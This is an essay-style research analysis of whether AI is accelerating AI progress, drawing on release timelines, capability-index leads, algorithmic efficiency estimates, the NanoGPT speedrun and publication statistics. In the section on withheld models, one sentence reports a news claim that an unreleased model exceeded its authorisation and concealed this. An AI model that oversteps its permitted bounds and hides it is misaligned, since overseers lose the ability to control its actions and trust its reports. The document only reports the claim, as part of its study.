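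Releases then sped up in late 2026. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an Indian newspaper report that counts small variants and includes Meta, lists 44 models from four companies in 2026 up to 18 November. Twelve of them came out in the last six weeks of that period, about 2.4 times the rate earlier in the year. Google released four of the twelve, all in the Gemini 4 family. Lists like this can also count one model twice. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

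### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 had the highest ECI score of any public model for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days, followed by o1-mini, for 96 days.

Many of these changes were small relative to the uncertainty in the scores. In the September data, nine of the 17 steps from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 were smaller than two points, while the 90% interval around a leading model's score is usually three to seven points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change at the top, and it recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks. GPT-5.5 Pro led Fable 5 by 0.3 points in the June figures but trailed it by 0.8 in the September figures. Epoch AI says that several models would have held the lead moderately longer if it counted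 only statistically significant changes.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the shorter leads as a sign of fiercer competition, with more frequent but smaller improvements. This is partly right, but in eight of the 17 changes of lead, OpenAI replaced one of its own models. Turnover also slowed in the summer of 2026. Fable 5 led for 12 weeks, one of the longest leads since GPT-4's, until Anthropic released Fable 5.1.

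### Why more releases need not mean faster progress

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's best internal model improves by 1.2 points every month. If the company releases a model every six months, each scores 7.2 points higher than the last; if it releases one every three months, each scores 3.6 points higher. It releases twice as many models on the faster schedule, but a line through the scores on release days has the same slope.

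The switch has one real effect on the public record. The best public model is now six weeks old on average instead of three months, which raises the average score available to the public by a one-time 1.8 points. Someone who tracked the best available score day by day could mistake this for faster progress. The increase is nearly as large as the 2 to 2.6 points a year that we would expect AI to have been adding in early 2026. Joining the record scores with sloping lines, as Epoch AI did in one version of its analysis, largely avoids the problem.

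Anthropic's record mixes the two. Its models gained about 13 points a year between the third and fourth generations, and about 18 or 19 between the fourth and fifth. Progress was therefore only about 1.4 times as fast, although releases became twice as frequent.

Companies can release models so often partly because several models can share one pretrained network. A company can continue reinforcement learning on a network it already has and release the result under a new version number. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the AI industry, describes some evidence on this that OpenAI published in November 2026. The evidence uses log-perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next word of a text. On Parekh's reading of OpenAI's chart, log-perplexity fell only from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.87 for GPT-5.3-Codex almost three years later. Over the same period OpenAI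 beat its own ECI record 11 times and gained 30 points, so most of the gain must have come from what it did after pretraining.

This explanation works less well for 2026. The same measure fell from 0.87 in February to about 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, almost three times as far in nine months. OpenAI's underlying networks were therefore improving quickly, but the cause could just as easily have been larger training runs as AI's help with research. OpenAI calculates the measure on its own data, so it can't be compared with other companies' figures.

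Competition can also shorten the time between records without anyone working faster. If three companies each release a record-setting model every six months, at evenly staggered times, there is a new record every two months, compared with every six months if there were only one company.

Another problem is deciding when a model came out. OpenAI announced o3 three days after releasing o1 but released o3 only four months later, so the interval between the two models is either three days or 120. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November, but on 2 November a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), already described it as newly released. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company gave the model to some organisations first and to paying users over the following days. An uncertainty of a few days has little effect on a yearly trend,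 but it matters a good deal for measuring leads that typically last seven weeks.

Finally, a release may bring a lower price instead of a higher score. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The ECI does not measure cost, so a company could make its models much cheaper without raising their scores.

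### Models the public could not use

In 2026, public release dates began to understate progress because companies held back some of their strongest models for safety reasons. The clearest case is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but did not release generally. If the outside estimate of its score, about 161, is roughly right, it scored five points higher than Claude Opus 4.7, the next Claude model available to the public.

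This makes Anthropic's public record look uneven. Its best public score rose by only 2.8 points from February to late May, or about 9 points a year, and then Fable 5 added 4.8 points in 12 days. If we date the gain to April, most of the jump happens two months earlier and the spring slowdown disappears, so neither the slowdown nor the June jump is good evidence of how fast Anthropic's research was going.

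OpenAI never publicly released GPT-6.1 Astra. 凤凰网, whose article relies partly on leaks, reports that the model had exceeded its authorisation and concealed this, and that GPT-6.2 fixed the problem. The 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra therefore look like one long interval with one large gain, although OpenAI built another model in between. Some models reach only selected customers. Mythos 5.2 is restricted to verified organisations, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers.

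Parekh also reports that OpenAI has an unreleased model with a log-perplexity of about 0.73. At 2026's rate of progress, the gap between that model and GPT-6.2 Astra is about two and a half months. This estimate is rough because the numbers come from a chart and the measure leaves out gains from reasoning.

When a company withholds a finished model, its own staff can still use it, so progress inside the company continues while the public record falls behind. Pausing training slows progress itself. At 14 points a year, a two-week pause sets scores back by about half a point, which is too little to notice. A long pause could hide a real AI-driven speedup even from someone who can see the company's internal scores.

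The public record can rise suddenly when companies release gains they had withheld. By late November, the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both scored about 174, according to Parekh. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also says that both models top the index. GPT-6 Astra had scored 166 in early September, so the record rose about 8 points in roughly ten weeks. Epoch AI's trend line predicted only about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval reaching about 174.

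Delays may explain part of that jump, but they only move gains from one date to another, so we can allow for them by measuring across the whole period, including the slow summer. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the record rose by about 19 points a year, compared with 14 or 15 before. So progress at the public frontier may have sped up late in 2026, after the period in which Epoch AI found steady progress. I would treat this cautiously, because it depends on two new scores, and Epoch AI may have recalculated the index since it scored GPT-6 Astra.

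AI could also make releases more frequent without speeding up research much. Testing a model, writing its documentation and building the software around it all take staff time, and AI tools can help with them. A company that did this work twice as fast could release updates more often even if its researchers made discoveries at the same rate. The interval between newly pretrained networks would be better evidence of faster research, because a company can't shorten it just by preparing releases faster. But companies rarely disclose which of their models share a network, so outsiders can't measure that interval.

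## Has algorithmic efficiency been rising faster since 2023?

Algorithmic efficiency probably began to rise faster in 2024, if we count every improvement that doesn't come from extra training compute. On narrower definitions, either the data show no clear change or nobody has measured the pace the same way before and after 2023. Published estimates have risen from about threefold a year to as much as sixtyfold, mostly because researchers have measured different things.

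### How researchers measure a gain

A company can release models more often without doing better research, but it needs better methods or better data to match an old model with less compute. Researchers therefore fix a level of performance and compare the training compute that developers needed to reach it at two dates:

yearly gain = (earlier compute ÷ later compute)^(12 ÷ months between them)

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early estimate of algorithmic progress by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They rebuilt 15 popular models and found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. That is an average efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year.

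The same formula can give a very different answer for language models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compares two models by the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on tests, although Alibaba used about a tenth of the compute to train it. A tenfold reduction in 7.5 months is equivalent to about 40-fold a year (10 to the power of 12 ÷ 7.5).

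Part of the newer model's lead came from reasoning at length before answering. It wrote so much more text that it cost more to run than the older, larger model. But the two models were also close in ability after pretraining alone, so reasoning can't explain the whole saving.

The result also depends on how hard the target is. Early models can reach an easy target just by using more compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. If early models could hardly have reached the target with any amount of compute, algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress.

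### The main estimates

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), whose lead author, Anson Ho, also led the work behind the ECI, covers models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. Epoch AI now gives this yearly rate a 95% interval of 1.5- to 64-fold. The method assumes that all developers have equally good software at any one date, which Ho concedes is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimate much too high.

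For their December 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues related each model's capability to its training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises when compute grows about 2.7-fold, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average over three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed to reach the same capability fell about 6-fold each year. But using k from Llama 2 alone would give 4-fold and from Llama 3.1 alone 20-fold, and the full range runs from 1-fold (no change) to 50-fold.

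MIRI applied the more direct method used in the Qwen example to models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a dozen scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it fitted a line through the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The median estimate was a 16-fold efficiency gain per year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was 57-fold. Estimates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

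Two groups trained models themselves and found slower gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed known improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Extrapolating to large training runs, they estimated that algorithmic efficiency rose about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, slightly less than the 2.5-fold Cunningham and colleagues quoted from the group's work.

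In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author took one public model design and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Better text cut the compute needed 12-fold over the period, and better designs cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, much less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two savings. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap: improvements that should have multiplied to 21.7-fold saved only 7.9-fold when combined.

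| Source | Period | What it measures | Yearly gain | Does it show a change since 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2012–2023 | Pretraining | 3 (1.5 to 64) | No, the data end in 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | Up to November 2025 | The most capable models, mostly pretraining | 6 (1 to 50) | No, it gives one average |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | The cheapest model to reach each score | 16 or 57 | Little change from mid-2024, and no data from before 2023 |
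| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Pretraining, extrapolated to large runs | 2.1 | No, the data end in 2023 |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | 2019–2025 | Pretraining of small models, including better text | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) | No, it gives one average |

### Why the estimates don't form a trend

The three estimates based on released models seem to show a steep acceleration, from 3-fold in 2024 to 6-fold and then 16-fold or more at the end of 2025. Two other guesses fit this pattern. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessing about 4-fold in 2025, and Ho's latest guess, which covers all kinds of training, is about 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. But these figures differ in many ways besides their dates.

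MIRI measured catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers learn to reach an existing capability with less compute. Frontier progress is how much the best models improve at a given amount of compute because of better algorithms. AI's help at the leading companies should show up first in frontier progress. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is possible and may know how the leader reached it.

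Followers can also learn from the leader's model through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. That saving of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation doesn't produce capabilities beyond those of the best existing model. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate, but developers often don't disclose which models are distilled. MIRI's author included them on purpose, reasoning that followers will in practice learn from existing models.

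The threefold figure also covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models arrived. Ho and a colleague estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on some benchmarks as they would have from ten times the pretraining compute. If pretraining kept improving threefold a year and reasoning training added a single tenfold gain over two years, the total gain would be 90-fold, or about 9.5-fold a year. This is close to Ho's latest guess, even though pretraining improves at a constant rate in this example and the boost from reasoning would not recur. Reasoning models also cost more to run, which estimates based on training compute leave out.

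Newer models also have an advantage on the benchmarks, partly because developers train for them. MIRI's index relies heavily on recent tests, including tests of software tool use, which hardly anyone trained models for in 2023. This makes older models look less efficient than they were.

The choice of models matters too. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which used unusually large amounts of compute, drove the result. Removing them lowered the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, so the commenter withdrew the claim. Individual results are still very noisy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached the same score band, probably with far less compute, and a week of algorithmic progress can't plausibly explain that difference.

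Finally, some gains grow with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the large runs of 2023, they estimated that an early Transformer would have needed 352 times less. The Transformer dates from 2017, so much of the measured progress after that came from using more compute on an old idea. The Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text together account for 88% of the gains the group could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

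This makes the measured rate depend on which design is the baseline. If developers kept using one modern design in ever larger runs, its efficiency would seem to rise by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with an ordinary Transformer. Faster growth in compute could look like faster progress in algorithms even if neither people nor AI had any new ideas. The evidence for this effect is limited because the group extrapolated from experiments more than 10,000 times smaller than the runs of 2023.

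The simplest way around these differences is to apply the same method to a different period. MIRI's author did this by using only models released since July 2024. The median estimate of catch-up progress was then about 17-fold a year instead of 16-fold, and the weighted average was about 71-fold instead of 57-fold. The two periods overlap and the weighted average is noisy, so these results don't clearly show that catch-up progress sped up after mid-2024.

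### Everything that compute doesn't explain

Forecasters often use "algorithmic progress" to mean any progress that extra compute doesn't explain. By this definition, it appears to have sped up in 2024. The ECI record rose about 7 points a year faster after April 2024 than before, while training compute seems to have grown no faster. At 4.5 points per doubling of effective compute, the extra 7 points require about 1.6 more doublings a year from something other than compute. If efficiency had been growing threefold a year before April 2024, it would have had to grow about ninefold a year afterward to explain the difference.

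This is the best evidence that efficiency began to rise faster after 2023, but it is not evidence that AI caused the speedup. The remainder also includes any flaws in the index and gains from reasoning models, which are a likelier cause than AI. The record then rose steadily until the summer of 2026, so the same calculation shows no second speedup in that period unless growth in training compute slowed.

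Better data probably accounts for much of the remainder. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that the term "algorithmic progress" is misleading for this reason. Ho makes a similar point by comparing GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If efficiency had risen tenfold a year, the newer model would be nearly a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't seem different enough to explain that. Ho suspects that better data explains much of the gap, along with gains that appear only at large scale.

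The importance of data affects how AI might speed up progress. Greenblatt noted, in response to the Dwarkesh Podcast experiments, that many past improvements in training text were changes that automated researchers could test by training models on different data and comparing the results. However, the experiments did not cover text written by AI models, so we can't infer from them how much AI has already contributed. Careful selection of text may also matter less for large models, which can learn from a much wider mixture.

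### Why prices are a weaker guide

Prices are public, unlike most figures for training compute, but they change for many reasons besides better algorithms. MIRI calculated that the price per token for a given score fell 37-fold a year at the median, or 82-fold on its weighted average. These figures don't account for how many tokens a model uses. In a separate study, Gundlach and others measured the total cost of running a benchmark and found that it fell only 5- to 10-fold a year. When they looked only at open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and adjusted for cheaper hardware, they estimated that algorithmic efficiency rose about threefold a year.

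A price also includes profit, so a company that cuts a model's price from five times its running cost to two and a half times halves the price without making the model more efficient. Developers can also lower running costs, and therefore prices, by spending more on training. A small network trained on far more text than usual can match a larger one and is cheaper to run, but training it this way takes more compute.

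Price data also can't show whether progress sped up after 2023, since MIRI's series begins only in November 2022. The sources MIRI cites find that prices fall faster at higher levels of capability, where the models are also newer. Prices may therefore be falling faster than before, but stronger competition could also explain that.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids many of these problems. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a given level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The target and hardware stay the same, and the code for every record is public. The table combines figures from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* and a METR analysis of the records. The yearly rates are rough.

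| Period | Record at start and end | Speedup at a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes to 3 minutes | 58-fold |
| January to July 2025 | About 3 minutes throughout | None |
| July to about October 2025 | About 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds | About 2.5-fold |
| About October 2025 to March 2026 | 2 minutes 20 seconds to 1 minute 26 seconds | About 3-fold |

The first period was mainly catch-up, as contributors adopted techniques that others had already published. After the pause in early 2025, the record began to fall again in July. The first records credited to AI agents came in late 2025, and the pace after that was similar to both the pace just before and the long-run average. In April, METR (2026) cited an estimate by Whitfill that training to the same level on the same hardware had become 707 times as fast since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019, a gain of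 about 2.5-fold a year. Much of this came from using the chips better, and the number of arithmetic operations needed fell only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

By March 2026, four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate ideas that borrowed from or adapted existing work, though recent records by people looked similar. One agent found that the software had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months. Nobody has published how many failed attempts came before these successes or how much the agents' developers spent on them.

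Contributors may also use AI tools without crediting them. In July, METR (2026) reported that the average improvement per record and the human effort behind each record had both stayed about the same since January 2025. METR had expected the effort to rise as improvements became harder to find. AI tools could have offset the rising difficulty, but METR didn't measure their effect, and its figures for human effort come from two interviews and an AI model's estimates. If AI did offset the difficulty, the speedrun would be a small example of AI helping without the trend speeding up.

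METR also tested what agents can do alone, in six expensive runs that started from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the results. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements. METR compares agents with people by finding the budget at which both would achieve the same gain, which was between zero and $3,000 for these runs. People need roughly $2,500 of work for each 1% improvement, so even the best agents had gained only a little over 1% at the budget where they matched people. METR thinks a more efficient setup would make the gains cheaper but probably not much larger.

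Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports a similar result from a related contest to reach the target in the fewest training steps. Over two weeks, agents did about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. At $2 an hour, the computing would have cost about $28,000, though the company used chips that would otherwise have been idle.

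## Are AI researchers publishing more per person?

On average, AI researchers are not publishing more papers each. The number of computer science papers on arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their work before peer review, almost doubled between 2021 and 2025, but so did the number of people writing them. Researchers who published in both years wrote more in 2025, and one leading conference seems to have received three times as many submissions in 2026 as the year before. However, the number of papers is only loosely related to progress in AI, so we can't tell from these figures whether AI is speeding up that progress.

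### Authors have multiplied as fast as papers

The best counts come from Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*. They took every arXiv paper with a computer science label from 2010 to 2025, worked out which names belonged to the same person, and split the credit for each paper equally among its authors. Someone who wrote two papers, each with three coauthors, gets credit for half a paper. Because the shares of a paper always add up to one:

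papers = number of authors × average papers per author

The first four rows of the table are their figures, and the totals follow from them.

| Authors | Number | Papers per author, 2021 | Papers per author, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in both years | 68,081 | 0.699 | 0.988 |
| Published in 2021 but not in 2025 | 87,539 | 0.342 | |
| Returned after a gap | 36,574 | | 0.493 |
| Newcomers since 2021 | 203,928 | | 0.328 |
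| *Everyone active in 2021* | *155,620* | *0.498* | |
| *Everyone active in 2025* | *308,583* | | *0.493* |

About 156,000 people wrote 77,500 papers in 2021, and about 309,000 people wrote 152,200 in 2025. Eight AI-related categories account for 70.5% of the growth since 2010–2012.

The trend in papers per AI researcher bends at most slightly after 2022. Li and colleagues attribute 98.9% of the growth in papers from 2022 to 2025 to growth in the number of authors, or 91.1% if they credit each paper only to its first author. Since papers about doubled between 2021 and 2025, the remaining 8.9% amounts to a rise of no more than about 6% in first-author papers per person over three years. The longer trend also hints at a bend. Papers per author fell from 0.58 in 2010–2012 to 0.498 in 2021, or about 1.5% a year, and then almost stopped falling. If the decline had continued at that rate, the 2025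 figure would have been about 5% lower than it was. But three dates are too few to tell when the decline slowed or why.

Researchers' publication lists have become longer because teams have grown. Between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, the average author went from 1.54 papers a year to 2.36, a 53% rise, while the average paper went from 2.64 authors to 4.75. If credit for each paper is divided among its authors, output per person fell 15%.

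In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) found that growth in computer science papers seemed to pick up after 2022. They did not calculate papers per author, but they found that teams in Asia also began to grow faster at about that time.

### The people who kept publishing

Authors who published in both 2021 and 2025 wrote 41% more in 2025 than in 2021. The average across all authors understates this increase because it includes many newcomers, who write about a third as much.

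We would expect help from AI to show up here, but other causes could produce the same rise. People still publishing after four years are the ones whose careers lasted, and they have had time to build research groups and join more projects. The natural comparison is with people who published in both 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT. If their output rose by 20%, for example, only the rest of the 41% rise would need a new explanation.

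The gains are also very uneven. Li and colleagues followed the researchers who had written the most first-author papers in 2018–2020. Among those in the top 5% who published in both 2021 and 2025, average output rose by about a third and the ninetieth percentile by two thirds, but the median stayed at two papers a year. A median counted in whole papers can miss a modest gain, so this doesn't rule out help for the typical researcher, but it does suggest that most of the increase came from a minority. In 2025, about 2,500 people, under 1% of authors, each earned credit for more than four papers, and together they produced 11% of the total.

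### What changed in 2026

Li and colleagues' counts end in 2025, so they cover only the first months of widespread use of coding agents. The main evidence for the period since then is the number of submissions to conferences, where AI researchers publish much of their most prestigious work.

Submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) grew by about 42% a year from the 2018 conference to the 2025 one, then by 67% for 2026. ICLR takes submissions in the year before each conference. It received 1,013 for 2018, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR statistics*, and 11,672 for 2025, according to the forum user root in *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*. ICLR (2026) counted 19,525 valid submissions for 2026.

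Neither rate is extraordinary for this field. *Strengthening Subcommunities* (2022) cites 2018 submission growth of 47% at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 50% at NeurIPS and almost 100% at ICLR, all before any useful AI assistance. By the conferences' own counts, submissions rose from about 3,400 in 2019 to 12,100 in 2025 at ICML, and from about 6,700 to 21,600 at NeurIPS. A single exponential curve closely fits the number of papers AI conferences published over the decade to 2024, according to *Position* (2025), a critique of the conference system.

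Submissions then jumped at some conferences. ICML (2026) reported 24,661, about twice as many as in 2025. In October 2026, Hiemstra (2026) wrote on Mastodon that ICLR had received about 60,000 submissions for 2027, more than for all its earlier editions combined. That figure is unofficial, but even if it is a third too high, submissions would still have doubled in a year. The Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026) reports a smaller increase of 24% at its main conference.

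The timing fits coding agents much better than ChatGPT, but we don't yet know whether the extra papers came from more people or from more papers per person. ICLR's organisers think newcomers are a large part of the increase. About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author qualified to review other papers. The organisers expected a much higher share for 2027, even though they had limited each newcomer to one such paper and everyone to 20 papers. ICLR publishes all authors' names once reviewing ends, so anyone will then be able to repeat Li and colleagues' calculation on the 60,000 submissions.

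Submission totals also count some papers more than once, because authors can send a rejected paper to the next conference, where it counts as new. ICLR rejected 8,408 papers for 2026, and ICML rejected about 18,000.

Quick counts can also mislead by using the wrong dates. *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026), a blog post about theoretical physics, first reported that arXiv submissions in one field had risen 73% between January 2025 and January 2026. A reader pointed out that the search had used the date of each paper's last revision, and the original submission dates gave a rise of 13%.

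### Do people write more after they adopt a language model?

Publication totals can't show who used AI. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., *Science*, 2025) tried to identify users from the text of 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences). The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then used the differences in word choice to build a detector that estimates how much of a new abstract a language model wrote.

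The study counted researchers as adopters from the month of their first flagged abstract, and compared their output before and after with that of similar researchers who had no flagged abstracts. Output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. On arXiv, the rise was 43% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions and 24% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the help was with writing in English.

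Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the original paper exaggerated the rise in output by dating adoption from each author's first flagged paper. Suppose a detector flags a fifth of papers at random, and authors' output varies by chance from month to month. The month before an author's first flag contains no flagged papers by definition, so output that month averages only 80% of its usual level. When output returns to normal, it appears to have risen by 25%, although nobody did anything differently.

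Renault and colleagues repeated the arXiv analysis and found a rise of about 43%. They then replaced the detector with a rule that flagged abstracts containing the word "data", "paper" or "find", and found a rise of about 45%. Flagging abstracts at random gave a rise of about 35%. The original detector gave a rise of about 12% on papers from before ChatGPT.

Kusumegi and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, acknowledged the flaw but argued that it could not explain the whole rise. When they flagged papers at random, at the same rate as their detector, the detector still showed output 13% to 20% higher. They also identified adopters from papers posted in 2023 and compared their output in early 2022 and early 2024. Output rose by 17% or 25%, depending on how strict the detector was, and the same test on data from before ChatGPT found no rise.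 A deliberately cautious comparison group gave about 7%. They don't claim that language models caused any of these gains, because people choose whether and when to adopt them. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports more AI-written text among authors who already posted more often.

A gain of 7% to 25% seems a fair estimate from this exchange, but it doesn't apply directly to AI research. Kusumegi and colleagues excluded the core AI fields to avoid mistaking the boom in AI research for an effect of the tools. Their data also end before reasoning models and coding agents.

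Repeating the study for later years will be harder. Bekkerman and colleagues found that use of the word "delve", once a telltale sign of ChatGPT, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that detectors can fail on model versions newer than those they were built on. More importantly, a researcher who has an agent run all the experiments and then writes the abstract by hand would count as never having used AI.

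### Why more papers need not mean more progress

The same study gives a reason to discount the extra papers. More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication in a journal or conference for papers without signs of AI help, but with a worse chance for papers with such signs. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024. Polished prose used to be a rough sign of care because it took effort to write, but it now takes very little.

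Faster writing can increase the number of papers without any extra research. A researcher who runs ten experiments a year might write up only the best two because each paper takes a month. If a paper takes a week, it becomes worthwhile to write up five, or to split the best two results into several papers, which more than doubles output from the same ten experiments.

ICLR and ICML both accepted about 27% of submissions for 2026, so submitting more papers is a good way to get more accepted, and the number of accepted papers grows with submissions. ICLR's organisers say that competition for jobs pushes even established researchers to use AI to produce far more papers than reviewers can handle. They also found submissions citing papers that don't exist. They acknowledge that their new limits give newcomers a reason to add a qualified reviewer as an author even if that person did none of the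 work, which could distort the count of authors as well.

The most serious problem with relying on paper counts is that frontier companies, where AI's effect should be strongest, now publish much less of their important research. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and described its training text. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the size, training compute, data and methods, citing competition and safety. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some papers on generative AI by six months. A researcher who leaves a university for such a company may stop appearing in the counts. More than half of the authors active on arXiv in 2021 posted no computer science paper there in 2025, and nobody knows how many of them still do research that their employers keep private.

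### A flat ratio could still hide a gain

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) defines research productivity as the growth rate of some useful quantity divided by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of the paper's data, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for chips therefore fell by about 7% a year. It also fell for crop yields and medicine, and by about 5% a year for the American economy as a whole.

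Papers per author stayed level between 2021 and 2025. If papers of a fixed quality became 5% harder to write each year, papers per author should have fallen by almost a fifth over that period. Researchers would need to have become about 23% more productive to offset the difficulty. AI could have supplied part of that gain, along with better software and more computing power.

The argument only works if paper quality held steady, and the evidence from peer review suggests it has not. Bloom and colleagues avoid this problem by counting transistors and bushels of corn instead of papers, since those units stay the same from decade to decade.

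### What would be worth counting

The closest equivalent for AI would be gains in algorithmic efficiency. Each year, a team could draw a random sample of published methods, rebuild them in the same code, and measure how much compute each one saves at several model sizes. Dividing the total savings by the person-years of work behind those papers would give a figure that could be compared across years even if the number of papers changed. METR's analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun does something similar on a small scale. This would be expensive and would miss methods that companies keep secret.

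Experts could also compare pairs of papers from different years without knowing the dates, after an editor had rewritten both as plain summaries so that polished prose didn't reveal which was newer. They would then be judging old and new work by the same standard, which acceptance rates don't do. Citations are a worse measure because they take years to accumulate and are getting easier to get as reference lists grow longer. In computer science papers, the average list grew from 682 words in 2015 to 1,261 in 2025.

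Companies could measure research output even better, because they know which ideas their researchers tried, which ones made it into the next model, and how long each took. They could count how many improvements per researcher made it into the model, weighted by how much each one helped. This would measure the research that matters most to the trend.

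## Why might individual gains be missing from the totals?

Individual gains from AI can be missing from the totals because writing code is only one step in research, and the slower steps limit how much faster coding speeds up the whole. This may be enough to explain why Anthropic's staff merge eight times as much code while public capability scores have mostly kept rising at the same rate. Economists spent years on a similar puzzle about computers, and some of their explanations fit AI companies better than others.

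### The computer paradox

Robert Solow wrote in a 1987 book review, *We'd Better Watch Out*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms were buying computers, yet growth in output per hour of work had slowed. It averaged 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but only 1.2% between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology.

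One explanation is that the effect was real but too small to show up in the totals. Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, considers the argument that computers were not "everywhere", because they made up a fairly small share of the country's capital. Even a big improvement in a small part of the economy barely moves the total.

Gains can also cancel out. Suppose an airline uses a new booking system to win passengers from a rival. The airline does better and the rival does worse, but the country produces no more than before.

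Statistics may also miss the gains. Output is hard to measure in services. For example, a bank customer who no longer has to queue is better off, but no figure changes. Individual gains from AI are hard to measure too. Programmers in one trial overestimated how much AI helped them, but later trials may underestimate it. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the developers it surveyed had kept some tasks out of its study because they did not want to do them without AI. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most.

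The last explanation is delay, and the usual example is the electric motor.

### Forty years of electric motors

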